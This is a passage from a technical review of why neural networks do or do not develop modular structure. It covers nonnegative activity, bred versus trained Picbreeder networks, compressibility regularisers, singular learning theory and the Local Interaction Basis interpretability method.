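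Driscoll and colleagues offer an explanation for why softplus networks divide work between neurons when tanh networks do not. Softplus activity can never be negative, and they argue that if training also penalises high activity, motifs that might interfere with one another tend to end up on separate neurons.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) mathematically analyzed a simpler network in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. Its neurons must store several variables so that a linear readout can recover them exactly. Their activity cannot be negative, and the network should use as little energy as possible, with energy defined as the average sum of squared activities plus a penalty on squared weights.

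Suppose the network stores two variables, $a$ and $b$. In a modular pair of neurons, each neuron holds one variable. In a mixed pair, one neuron holds $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which turns the axes by 45 degrees. Each neuron adds a constant just large enough to keep its activity nonnegative. The penalty on weights is the same for both pairs, so the comparison depends only on activity.

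| Equally common values of $(a, b)$ | Modular pair | Mixed pair | Either pair, if activity can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the top row, $a$ and $b$ sometimes reach their lowest values together, so the neuron that holds their sum needs a large constant, which raises the mixed pair's energy use. In the bottom row, they never reach their lowest values together, so the mixed pair needs smaller constants and uses less energy than the modular pair.

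If activity can be negative, as with tanh, the constants are unnecessary and rotation does not change the energy. A penalty on energy then does not favor axes that align with individual neurons. This fits the results for tanh networks, whose modules were easier to find after rotation.

The two variables are uncorrelated in both rows, so the outcome depends on their joint range. Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for this kind of network. Measure each variable from its average, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Then draw the curve

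$$y^{\top} F^{-1} y = 1, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} (\min a)^2 & -\langle ab \rangle \\ -\langle ab \rangle & (\min b)^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\langle ab \rangle$ is the average of $a$ times $b$. The best network is modular exactly when the outline of the data encloses this curve, which is usually an ellipse. For both rows of the table, the curve is a circle of radius 1. The four points in the top row form a square that encloses the circle. Those in the bottom row form a diamond that does not.

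The condition implies that a few extreme examples can determine whether neurons specialise. In one of Dorrell's tests, removing a single data point from a corner turned a modular solution into a mixed one. The same tendency appeared in nonlinear networks, for which there is no proof. One network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When all combinations occurred, separate neurons represented the two answers. Leaving out combinations at the corners of the range made the neurons increasingly mixed, but leaving out the diagonal did not.

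The theory may also explain why two animal experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations, had different results. In one experiment, rewards stayed in fixed places for a whole day, and the cells came to represent a mixture of location and reward. In the other, rewards sometimes appeared at random, and the cells continued to represent location alone. Dorrell and colleagues trained simulated networks on a similar problem. Location and reward stayed in separate neurons as long as some rooms had random rewards, even when location and reward were correlated overall.

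This theory is harder to apply to Yang's networks. The proof assumes that the network must recover every combination perfectly, however rare. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very improbable combinations. Yang's networks also perform one task at a time. If one task's variables rest at zero while another task is running, the data resemble the bottom row of the table, where mixing is more efficient. But in a nonlinear network, unlike the linear one, the task input can silence a whole group of neurons, and Yang and colleagues found this kind of inhibition between groups that served different tasks.

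Another difficulty is that tanh cut off at zero never produces negative activity, yet most of Yang's networks that used it had only two clusters. Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks with this function and found that each neuron tended to vary in only a few stages of the tasks, as with softplus. The two groups used different measures, and Yang's result came only from gated networks, because the simpler ones failed to learn all 20 tasks. Non-negative activity is therefore a plausible cause of neuron-aligned modules, but it may not be enough by itself.

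Some neurons may seem to respond to several variables only because the investigator has missed one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron tracked only one object. An investigator who knew of only two of the objects would see the neurons that tracked the third as responding to both of the others.

### Modular wiring without separate functions

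Any two neurons in Yang's and Driscoll's networks could form a connection, and the clusters appeared without a penalty on connections between groups. Functions can therefore separate in a network whose wiring is not divided from the start. Dividing the wiring also does not guarantee specialisation. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, the two halves of each network specialised only when very few links joined them.

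*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a similar problem in classifiers. Forcing the weights into clusters reduces accuracy, and the clusters do not develop meaningful roles. The paper instead proposes making groups of neurons compete for each input during training. Accuracy then stays close to that of an ordinary network, and different groups become active for different classes of input.

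## Two kinds of network that draw the same picture

If a network's only input is a position in a picture, we can run it at every position and view each neuron's activity as a picture. Most networks have far too many possible inputs for anyone to see everything a neuron does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) used networks that take only a position as input to compare two ways of arriving at the same output. People bred one network, which draws a skull, on the website Picbreeder. The other was trained by gradient descent to copy that skull. The two pictures look the same, but only the bred network appears to consist of sensible parts.

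### One network per picture

Each network takes a pixel's horizontal position $x$, vertical position $y$ and distance from the centre, along with a constant. It returns three numbers that set the pixel's colour. Running the network once per pixel produces a single picture, which shows everything the network can do. Each hidden neuron also has one activation per pixel, so its activations can be drawn as a picture too.

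The neurons use several activation functions, including sines and bell curves. A neuron that applies a bell curve to $x$ has the same activation at $x$ and $-x$, so its picture is symmetric. Later neurons that build on this one, and not on $x$ itself, can also be symmetric.

Picbreeder ran from 2008 to about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site randomly altered the networks that drew them to produce the next 15. A mutation could change a weight or add a neuron or a connection, so the networks started small and grew. Visitors published the pictures they liked, and other people could breed from them. The site set no target, so a visitor who saw a teapot among the offspring of an egg could start breeding teapots. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 9,758 published pictures and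 their ancestors.

Breeding had produced irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave the skull network random weights and trained it with this wiring, it got stuck in all three attempts. They therefore rebuilt the bred network in regular layers, adding neurons that pass a value on unchanged, so that it still computed exactly the same thing. They then gave a copy of the rebuilt network random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels. The bred network's weights fit this layout, so training could in principle have found them.

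### Inside the two skulls

| | Bred network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right symmetry | Appears early and persists through the layers | Missing from all 12 layers before the output |
| Distinct internal patterns | 24 | Far more (no count given) |
| Effect of changing one weight | Usually another orderly skull | A meaningless distortion |

In the bred network, separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. One weight controls the height of the mouth. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face intact. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best, but also published the results for every weight.

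The difference in the number of patterns comes partly from the set-up. Many neurons in the layout exist only to pass on a value, so in the bred network they repeat earlier patterns. Training could use those neurons for anything, and the loss did not penalise new patterns.

Comparing the networks by varying single weights also favours the bred one. Picbreeder's mutations changed weights, and visitors kept the lines whose offspring looked interesting. A network would have left few descendants if most mutations ruined its picture. Gradient descent did not reward a skull that was easy to modify, because the loss measured only how well the network copied one picture.

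Kumar and colleagues call what they found in the trained network a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one concept in several disconnected places. For example, separate calculations produce the two sides of the skull. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect one another, so changing one weight disorganises the whole picture. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which each concept has a single mechanism and independent concepts have separate ones. The network bred to draw the skull comes close to this. They hypothesise that training a network for a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce the fractured and entangled kind.

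"Factored" is close to the functional sense of "module", but "unified" adds a requirement of reuse. A network can meet one condition without the other. Csordás and colleagues' network learned addition twice, in separate parts, so it was fractured but hardly entangled.

Two other pictures gave similar results. In the network bred to draw an apple, the stem, the body and the background have separate neurons, and changing one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the network trained to draw it, weights that change the size of the fruit also change the stem. Networks with a more standard activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, had irregular patterns too.

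Three pictures are a small sample, and Kumar and colleagues judged the patterns by eye, without ablation tests or modularity scores. They cite an earlier study of Picbreeder which found that orderly networks were common there, so the skull's network is probably not an exception.

### Whether other axes would reveal order

The network trained to draw the skull might have orderly parts that don't correspond to single neurons, as in the tanh networks where Saha and colleagues found modules after rotation. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely because the network contains many fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also ran two checks.

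The first used principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's axes with new perpendicular ones. The first new axis follows the direction in which activity varies most from pixel to pixel, the second follows the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The patterns along these axes looked slightly more orderly, but still much less orderly than those in the bred network.

For the second check, they changed a whole column of a layer's weights at once, in random proportions. This amounts to changing a single weight after a random rotation of the axes. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained skull still became distorted.

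Principal components can miss modules even in a layer as simple as the two-neuron one that held $a - b$ and $a + b$. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently and by the same amount, the activity spreads equally in every direction, so the principal components need not line up with the axes that separate $a$ from $b$.

Saha and colleagues' control tests showed that random directions are also unlikely to line up with the right axes. A skull network with separate parts for the eyes and the jaw could therefore look as if those parts were mixed together when viewed along random directions. Each column also belongs to a single neuron, so one end of every change stayed on the original axes.

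The second check does show that the difference between the two skulls isn't just an effect of looking at individual neurons. If every pattern in a layer is symmetric, any weighted sum of those patterns is too, so any rotation of the layer produces only symmetric patterns. By the same reasoning, no rotation can make all the patterns symmetric in a layer that contains asymmetric ones. At best, it could put the symmetric patterns in one part of the layer and the rest in another.

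Rotation can also make a fractured network look unified. Suppose one neuron draws the left eye and another draws the right eye, each by its own calculation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one direction that shows both eyes and another that shows the difference between them. The first looks like a single symmetric feature, but the network still calculates each eye separately. One has to trace the weights that produce the eyes to find out whether they share a calculation.

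The reply therefore rules out some simple explanations but not hidden modules in general. Kumar and colleagues did not try slanted axes, curved features, more features than neurons, or any method that divides the weights themselves into parts. A stronger test would search the network trained to draw the skull for axes that separate, for example, the eyes from the mouth, then remove each axis in turn and see what disappears from the picture. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how often such a separation appears by chance.

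*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem. Many internal coordinate systems produce the same predictions, so training for accuracy alone does not favour one with separate parts. Thomas did not test this experimentally.

### Where the bred network's order came from

The skull's ancestors became symmetric between about the 20th and 36th steps of its recorded history, long before any of them looked like a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth came next. Kumar and colleagues think this order explains the result, because each new feature built on the symmetry already there. Gradient descent fitted the skull image directly, adjusting both sides at once.

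But the two networks differ in more than the order of learning. The bred one started small and grew, and people with a taste for symmetry chose its ancestors. It also had no fixed target, and visitors' changing interests may have acted a little like Kashtan and Alon's modularly varying goals. An older experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite used the same evolutionary algorithm, but with existing Picbreeder pictures as the explicit target and no people choosing. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, so gradual growth was not enough to keep them compact. But the experiment removed both human taste and the freedom from a target, and the loss of either could explain the larger networks.

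Earle and colleagues reran Picbreeder, replacing its visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Like the visitors, the models had no target. They bred each picture for 20 generations before publishing it, and could then build on one another's published pictures. The human collection was more varied and evocative, and people took larger steps between published pictures. One human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a line bred by the models reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues studied the pictures but not the networks' internal patterns. Examining those patterns would show whether breeding without a target is enough to produce unified parts when no human chooses the pictures.

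Wiring may also matter. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, gave its adjustable weights new random values and trained it. With suitable settings, many internal patterns became symmetric, although training never reached the bred solution.

They also pruned dense trained networks. Whenever two neurons in a layer had nearly identical pictures, they deleted one at random, retrained the network and repeated the process. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetric. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so it mattered which connections remained and not only how many. Because the network kept training between rounds, the pruning may have created the order instead of uncovering it.

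To measure the effect, Do and colleagues changed each nonzero weight slightly and used an AI model to judge whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 for the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while the new method always scored above 0. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell quickly with more or fewer. However, a weight that does nothing would also pass this test, so the score measures how well a picture survives small changes, not whether the network has separate parts.

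Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. They argue that the share of good solutions that are orderly shrinks toward zero as networks grow wider or deeper than necessary. In one passage, they predict that nearly all good solutions are orderly when the network is the ideal size, but their own table gives a share of about 0.3% for a task with three parts.

### From a skull to language models

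Kumar and colleagues compare the skull to everything a language model can do, since the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. They worry that a language model could answer a huge range of questions well and still have a fractured, entangled internal structure, which would make it hard to extend to topics with little training data. They suggest that learning many subjects at once contributes to the problem. For example, a model trained on calculus before it can do arithmetic reliably may develop a separate, makeshift way of doing arithmetic for calculus.

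Some of their evidence comes from inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed when given the same instruction for words. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

These were a few trials on models that are now old, and the mistakes have other possible explanations. GPT-3 might have had one procedure for adding and sometimes given it the wrong numbers. GPT-4 got the animals right, which could mean either that its arithmetic had become unified or that separate procedures now covered more cases. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. But behaviour alone cannot settle the question if failures count as evidence for the hypothesis and successes don't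 count against it.

Studies of models' internal mechanisms are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, which kept track of the board with many narrow rules about particular squares. Other researchers found that language models do arithmetic partly with rules that apply only to certain ranges of numbers. Both findings support the claim that models are fractured, but they are weaker evidence of entanglement, because many narrow rules can still consist of separate parts.

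Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition probably results from fractured and entangled circuitry. That doesn't follow, because functions can stay separate even when features share neurons, as in the earlier example of grammar and meaning.

The largest gap in the analogy is that the skull network never had to generalise. It trained on every pixel of the picture it had to draw, so it could treat the two sides separately without raising its loss. Language models have to handle text they have never seen. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such models memorise their training data until there is too much of it for their size, and then begin to generalise.

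Kumar and colleagues propose testing this directly by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and checking whether symmetry appears inside it. Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures and found that its internal patterns became less orderly, even after pruning. But training on three pictures puts little pressure on a network to learn what they have in common, unlike training on a large set of skulls.

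Later evidence is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues note that researchers have found simple, regular structures in language models for counting, days of the week and colours. They also cite a test in which changing a prompt without changing its meaning lowered GPT-5's instruction-following score by 18.3%. They suggest that models may represent topics with plenty of data in a more unified way than topics with little. This is plausible, but they did not test it on a language model.

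### Rewarding regular patterns

Sheppard and colleagues tried to make gradient descent produce more orderly networks. (Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull study.) They added an auxiliary network, which they call a *unified factored organizer*. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input down to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. The main network trains on the loss

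$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the autoencoder's average squared error in reconstructing the main network's activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error matters. The main network therefore has to do its task with activity that is easy to compress. Sheppard and colleagues rescale each neuron's activity to a standard size so that the main network can't reduce the error just by making its activity smaller.

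The autoencoder trains at the same time, but only on the activity it already reconstructs best. If it trained on all the activity, it would adapt to the irregular patterns, and training would do less to change them in the main network.

They tested two versions on the butterfly. One compressed each neuron's picture from 65,536 values to two. The other compressed a whole layer's activity at a single pixel into four numbers. In successful runs of both versions, more neurons had symmetric pictures than after ordinary training. The networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and some runs with unlucky starting weights or poor settings copied the picture badly.

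Sheppard and colleagues judged the butterfly networks by eye and did not report what happens when single weights change. A network can also have regular patterns without having modules. For example, a layer of identical neurons would be very easy to compress but would have no separate parts, and the first version did produce many redundant neurons.

Sheppard and colleagues then measured the effect on *grokking*, in which a network learns its training examples quickly but starts to solve new ones only much later. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems, and they recorded how many training steps it took to first solve at least 99% of the other half. Some versions compressed the activity of neurons, and others compressed attention weights, which set how much the model draws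 on each earlier position in the input. They ran each version eight times, with and without *weight decay*, a standard method that shrinks the weights a little at every step. The table gives the median number of training steps, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Activity compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
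| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |
| Each neuron across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | No median (1 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |

The fastest version was about 12 times as fast as ordinary training with weight decay and 114 times as fast without it. But in two of its eight runs without weight decay, the transformer had still not generalised after 4 million steps. Compressing a layer's attention weights was a little slower but worked every time.

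Part of the benefit came from the bottleneck alone. With weight decay, an autoencoder that kept its random starting weights made training two to three times as fast when it compressed whole layers. But when it compressed single attention weights, only one run in eight generalised within 150,000 steps. An autoencoder that learned from all the activity helped less than one that learned selectively.

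The exact speed-ups depend on the baseline. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the settings of each version by trial and error, but they used only one strength of weight decay, partly because ordinary training at that strength generalised reliably after about 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap. They also measured speed in training steps, not computing time, and each step takes more computation with an autoencoder.

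The fastest version would be hard to use on a language model because its autoencoder needs a fixed place for every possible input, which is practical for 9,312 division problems but not for ordinary text. The versions that compress one layer at a time avoid this problem, but Sheppard and colleagues have tried them only on small networks with fixed-length inputs.

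## Why gradient descent might favour modules, and a basis built on the argument

Sheppard and colleagues added a term to the loss to get more regular patterns. Some researchers think gradient descent tends towards modular networks even without such a term, because many networks can reach the same loss and training may produce some of them more often than others. This line of work began with the 2022 AI Safety Camp team that had tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's experiment. The team also looked for a better definition of modularity in the series of posts that CallumMcDougall collected.

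### Measuring what parts tell each other

In June 2022, Lange and colleagues noted that defining modularity was still an open problem. They objected to scores such as $Q$ because these are usually based on the weights. A large weight may carry no information, for example if the neuron it comes from is never active or if a second connection always cancels it.

The standard alternative is mutual information, the number of bits that one neuron's activation reveals about another's. But two neurons can have high mutual information even when no information passes between them. Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two separate calculations. If half the pictures contain one duck with its shadow and the other half contain neither, the two counts always agree, and their mutual information is one bit.

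The team therefore proposed intervening. They would run the network normally and record how often neuron B takes each value. Then they would run it again, setting B to values drawn from that record regardless of the input, and watch neuron C. The information that B sends to C is

$$I(B \to C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid \text{do}(b)) \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid \text{do}(b))}{P(c)}$$

where $\text{do}(b)$ means forcing B to take the value $b$. Changing the duck count has no effect on the shadow count, so the result is zero. If C copied B, it would be one bit.

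This formula can miss a single neuron's influence on another. Suppose C computes the XOR of B and a third neuron, and B and the third neuron are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Forcing B to be 1 leaves C equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the formula gives zero even though C always depends on B. Treating C and the third neuron as one group solves the problem, because their values together determine B's.

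To score a whole network, the team would try every way of splitting it into two groups and measure how much information passes between them. The split with the least exchange gives the modules, and the score is the average exchange over all splits, divided by that minimum. Trying every split would take far too long on a real network, and the method would need a correction for very small groups, which never exchange much. The team had not proved that the measure was right and had checked it only on a thought experiment about coin tosses.

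### Solutions with more room around them

The team also studied which solutions training is likely to reach. One approach starts from degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing what it computes. For example, if a neuron turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

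Because of this freedom, solutions form surfaces in the space of parameter settings. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* argues that each training example removes at most one dimension from such a surface, so the surface for a network with $n$ parameters trained on $k$ examples has at least $n-k$ dimensions. All else equal, a surface with more dimensions should attract training runs from a larger region.

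*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) related the size of this region to the curvature of the loss. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* describes how enthusiasm for using curvature to predict how well networks generalise later faded. Curvature can also mislead, because the loss may be flat in some direction near a point but change further along it.

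Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the volume of parameter space where the loss is below some threshold $\varepsilon$. The *effective parameter count* describes how fast this volume $V$ shrinks as the threshold falls:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 2\,\varepsilon \,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon} \log V(\varepsilon)$$

Each effective parameter makes the volume roughly ten times smaller when the threshold becomes a hundred times smaller. The table shows four possible losses for a network with two parameters, each between −1 and 1.

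| Loss | Share of settings with a loss below 0.0001 | Effective parameters as the threshold approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100% | 0 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | 5.6% | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | 1% | 1 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 0.008% | 2 |

In the second row, either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero, but they can't both vary at once, so the solutions form a cross instead of filling the square. Two free directions therefore count for less when they interfere with each other.

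*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) used this to argue that training favours modules. (Lucius Bushnaq had been on the Safety Camp team.) If two parts of a network don't interact, changing one along a free direction doesn't affect which directions are free in the other, so the network keeps the free directions of both. If the parts do interact, some of those directions may no longer be free.

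A network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show this:

$$y_1 = b\,a\,x_1, \qquad y_2 = d\,c\,x_2 + w\,a\,x_1$$

Weights $a$ and $b$ form one module, $c$ and $d$ form the other, and $w$ is a cross-connection from the middle of the first module to the output of the second. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ all equal 1. If $w = 0$, we can double $a$ and halve $b$ without changing either output, and we can do the same with $c$ and $d$. If $w = 0.5$, doubling $a$ doubles the effect of $x_1$ on $y_2$, so we can now do this only with $c$ and $d$.

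| | Free directions if $w$ stays fixed | Free directions if $w$ can change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules ($w = 0$) | 2 | 2 |
| Connected modules ($w = 0.5$) | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows a gap in the argument. If $w$ can change, halving $w$ makes up for doubling $a$, and the connected network is as free as the separate one. Bushnaq and colleagues hold the cross-connections fixed, and they acknowledge that this prevents them from concluding that modular networks reliably have fewer effective parameters. Tangled solutions might also be far more numerous than modular ones, or a task might have no modular solution with a low loss.

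The argument also suggests how to count cross-connections when looking for modules. Each neuron that influences another module removes some freedom, and a weak connection removes less than a strong one. If every full-strength connection removes the same amount, a connection of strength $w$ between $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and 1 removes this fraction of it:

$$1 - 2\,\frac{\log w}{\log \varepsilon}$$

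With a threshold of 0.0001, a connection of strength 1 has its full effect, one of 0.1 has half, and one of 0.01 has none. Two connections of 0.1 therefore matter as much as one of 1, although their strengths add up to only 0.2. This assumes that the connections constrain the network independently, which Bushnaq and colleagues think is rarely exactly true.

### Learning one piece at a time

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which in effect compares every possible parameter setting with the data. Gradient descent uses only information about settings close to its current one. In a 2025 update, John Wentworth wrote that the theory, or something like it, was probably a necessary foundation for understanding what networks learn. A commenter replied that this was probably wrong, because local search further limits what a network can learn.

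Suppose a solution has 1,000 pieces that do nothing useful until all of them are in place. The loss doesn't fall until then, so gradient descent does no better than wandering at random. The commenter estimated that the number of steps needed grows like $e^{1000c}$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training algorithm. If the network can instead learn the solution in chunks of at most 50 pieces, each of which lowers the loss a little, the time grows only like $e^{50c}$. If $c$ were 0.1, learning all 1,000 pieces at once would take about $10^{43}$ steps, while learning 20 chunks of 50 would take about 3,000. Simon's watchmaker Hora finishes more watches than his rival for a similar reason, since he never has to get more than ten pieces right in a row.

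Subset parity is a task where this doesn't work. The network is given a string of random bits and must output whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd number of ones. If the subset has ten bits and the network has found nine, the tenth is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network's predictions are no better than chance and partial progress never lowers the loss. With ten relevant bits out of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible subsets.

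But parity on ten bits does have a modular solution, a chain of nine XOR modules in which each combines the next bit with the result so far. So the chunk argument is a reason to expect solutions whose parts are useful on their own during training, and modular solutions don't always have such parts.

Learning in chunks also doesn't guarantee a modular result. In one of the commenter's examples, a network first learns two independent chunks and then a smaller third one that joins them "into a single mechanistic whole". The argument therefore bears more on the order in which a network learns than on whether its parts stay separate. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics properly or tested the argument.

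### How noise chooses among equal solutions

A newer study looked directly at how gradient descent chooses among networks that compute the same function. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a network with two linear layers to copy its input:

$$f(x) = (I + W_2)(I + W_1)\,x$$

Setting both weight matrices to zero leaves only the identity matrix $I$ and solves the task. So does any invertible first layer followed by a second layer that undoes it. The target outputs in the training data included random noise. Training was also noisy because it estimated each step from a small batch of examples.

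With one input, each layer only multiplies by a number, $p$ or $q$, and any pair with $pq = 1$ is a solution. Training quickly reached this set and then drifted slowly along it until $p$ and $q$ were both 1 or both −1. Arditi and colleagues explain the drift by adding a term to the average loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient on one random batch, so the term favours points where gradients are small. For single examples, the average squared gradient is proportional to $p^2 + q^2$, which is 2 when $p = q = 1$ but 4.25 when $p = 2$ and $q = ½$.

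With 16 inputs and equal noise in every output, the term is lowest whenever the first layer rotates or reflects the inputs and the second layer reverses this. Trained networks ended up close to such solutions. Because the task consists of 16 independent copying jobs, the most obviously modular network would keep each input in its own channel. Noise alone did not favour that network over ones that spread every input across all the channels, but weight decay did, and it brought the trained networks close to the modular one.

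This result therefore counts against the idea that gradient descent generally divides work among neurons. It fits better with modules that only a rotation reveals. An arbitrary invertible first layer could put the 16 signals at oblique angles, whereas the solutions that noise favours keep them at right angles. Neither of the earlier arguments explains why the angles are right angles. Every solution has 256 free directions, so degeneracy does not distinguish between them, and the drift continues after the network has learned the task.

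When some outputs were noisier than others, the first layer scaled up their inputs in proportion to the fourth root of the noise variance, so sixteen times the variance doubled the scaling. Weight decay reduced these differences but did not remove them.

The way the network stored its weights had a larger effect. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, the weights fell towards zero even without weight decay, leaving every input in its own channel. The network could still compute the same functions, but noise now pushed it towards the modular solution. The same happened in some networks with nonlinear neurons between the two matrices, an arrangement that transformers also use.

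Whether gradient descent favours modules therefore depends on the network's design. The theory covers only small linear networks trained with a constant learning rate and fresh examples at every step. Even for these networks, its predictions were inaccurate in tests where the inputs and the noise varied along different axes.

### Removing the directions that do nothing

If much of a network's apparent structure comes from parameters that don't matter, removing them might make modules easier to see. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a method based on this idea. The method changes the axes of every layer in two steps.

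The method first finds a layer's principal components, drops those with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then works backwards from the output, calculating for every example in the data how much each feature in the next layer would change if this layer's activity moved slightly in each direction. Finally, it drops directions with almost no influence, aligns the remaining axes with the most influential directions and scales each axis by its influence.

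The second step can separate $a$ from $b$ in the two-neuron layer that held $a - b$ and $a + b$, where principal components could not. If the next layer multiplies $a$ by 3 and $b$ by 1, the directions with the most and least influence are $a$ and $b$, so the method recovers them. But it cannot identify them if the next layer uses both equally, because every rotation then fits equally well.

The method then measures how strongly each feature $j$ in one layer affects each feature $i$ in the next:

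$$A_{ij} = f_j \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z = t f} dt$$

Here $f$ is the layer's activity, and $F_i$ computes the next layer's feature $i$ from it. The formula gradually scales the whole layer's activity up from zero and adds up how much of the change in $F_i$ comes from feature $j$. If $F_i$ multiplies two features with values 2 and 3, each gets credit for 3 of the total 6. The method then squares these contributions so that positive and negative effects don't cancel, averages the squares over the data, and takes the square root.

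These interactions become the links of a graph. The method takes the logarithm of each link's strength, a step motivated by the degeneracy argument, and then uses a search algorithm to look for the division into modules with the highest Newman's $Q$.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on five small transformers that added numbers modulo 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so ideally each frequency would have its own module. In the simplest network, after some tuning, the modules mostly matched the frequencies. The results for the other four were less clear, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the module search was not reliable.

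The new axes did exclude more irrelevant activity. Across the five networks, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant features with principal components and 3 with the new basis. In all five, the attention layer also needed fewer links to keep 99.9% accuracy, but the layer after it needed fewer in only three. The features were not clearly easier to interpret.

The clearest success was on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The new basis needed fewer links than principal components in every layer of all five networks. In the network that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, 25 links between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy almost unchanged. The new basis also had a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set this direction to its average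 value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which confirms that the network used it. But these classifiers were poor, only slightly better than a method with no hidden layers.

The method largely failed on language models. In GPT2-small, a model with 85 million parameters, the four most important directions tracked a word's position in the text, and principal component analysis also found these. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that did not explain its weaker responses. Using either the method's directions or principal components, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the links before the loss rose by 0.1, and the remaining graph showed no sign of modules.

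They suspect superposition is the reason. Changing the axes of a layer with 768 dimensions can give at most 768 features, and a language model may represent many more. If so, the experiment is little evidence about whether language models have modules, because the method finds individual directions, not groups of overlapping features, and ranks them by influence rather than by function. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) built on the work on degeneracy, but divided up the weights instead of the activity.

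### A theory of interfaces

John Wentworth hopes for general laws about how patterns in the world end up inside trained or evolved systems. With such laws, a researcher could find these patterns in a network without knowing beforehand what they are. He sketches one approach in *Toward Statistical Mechanics of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*. Statistical mechanics predicts how a gas behaves from the statistics of its molecules, without following each one, and an interface is where one part of a system passes signals to another. Wentworth describes the piece as a rough illustration of the kind of theory he wants, not a solid result, and thinks it is probably not the right approach.

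The copying network has a very simple interface of this kind. Its two layers can use any code for the signals between them, as long as the second layer decodes what the first one encodes. For this network, Arditi and colleagues could use the noise in the training data to predict how strong each signal would be, but not which neurons would carry it.

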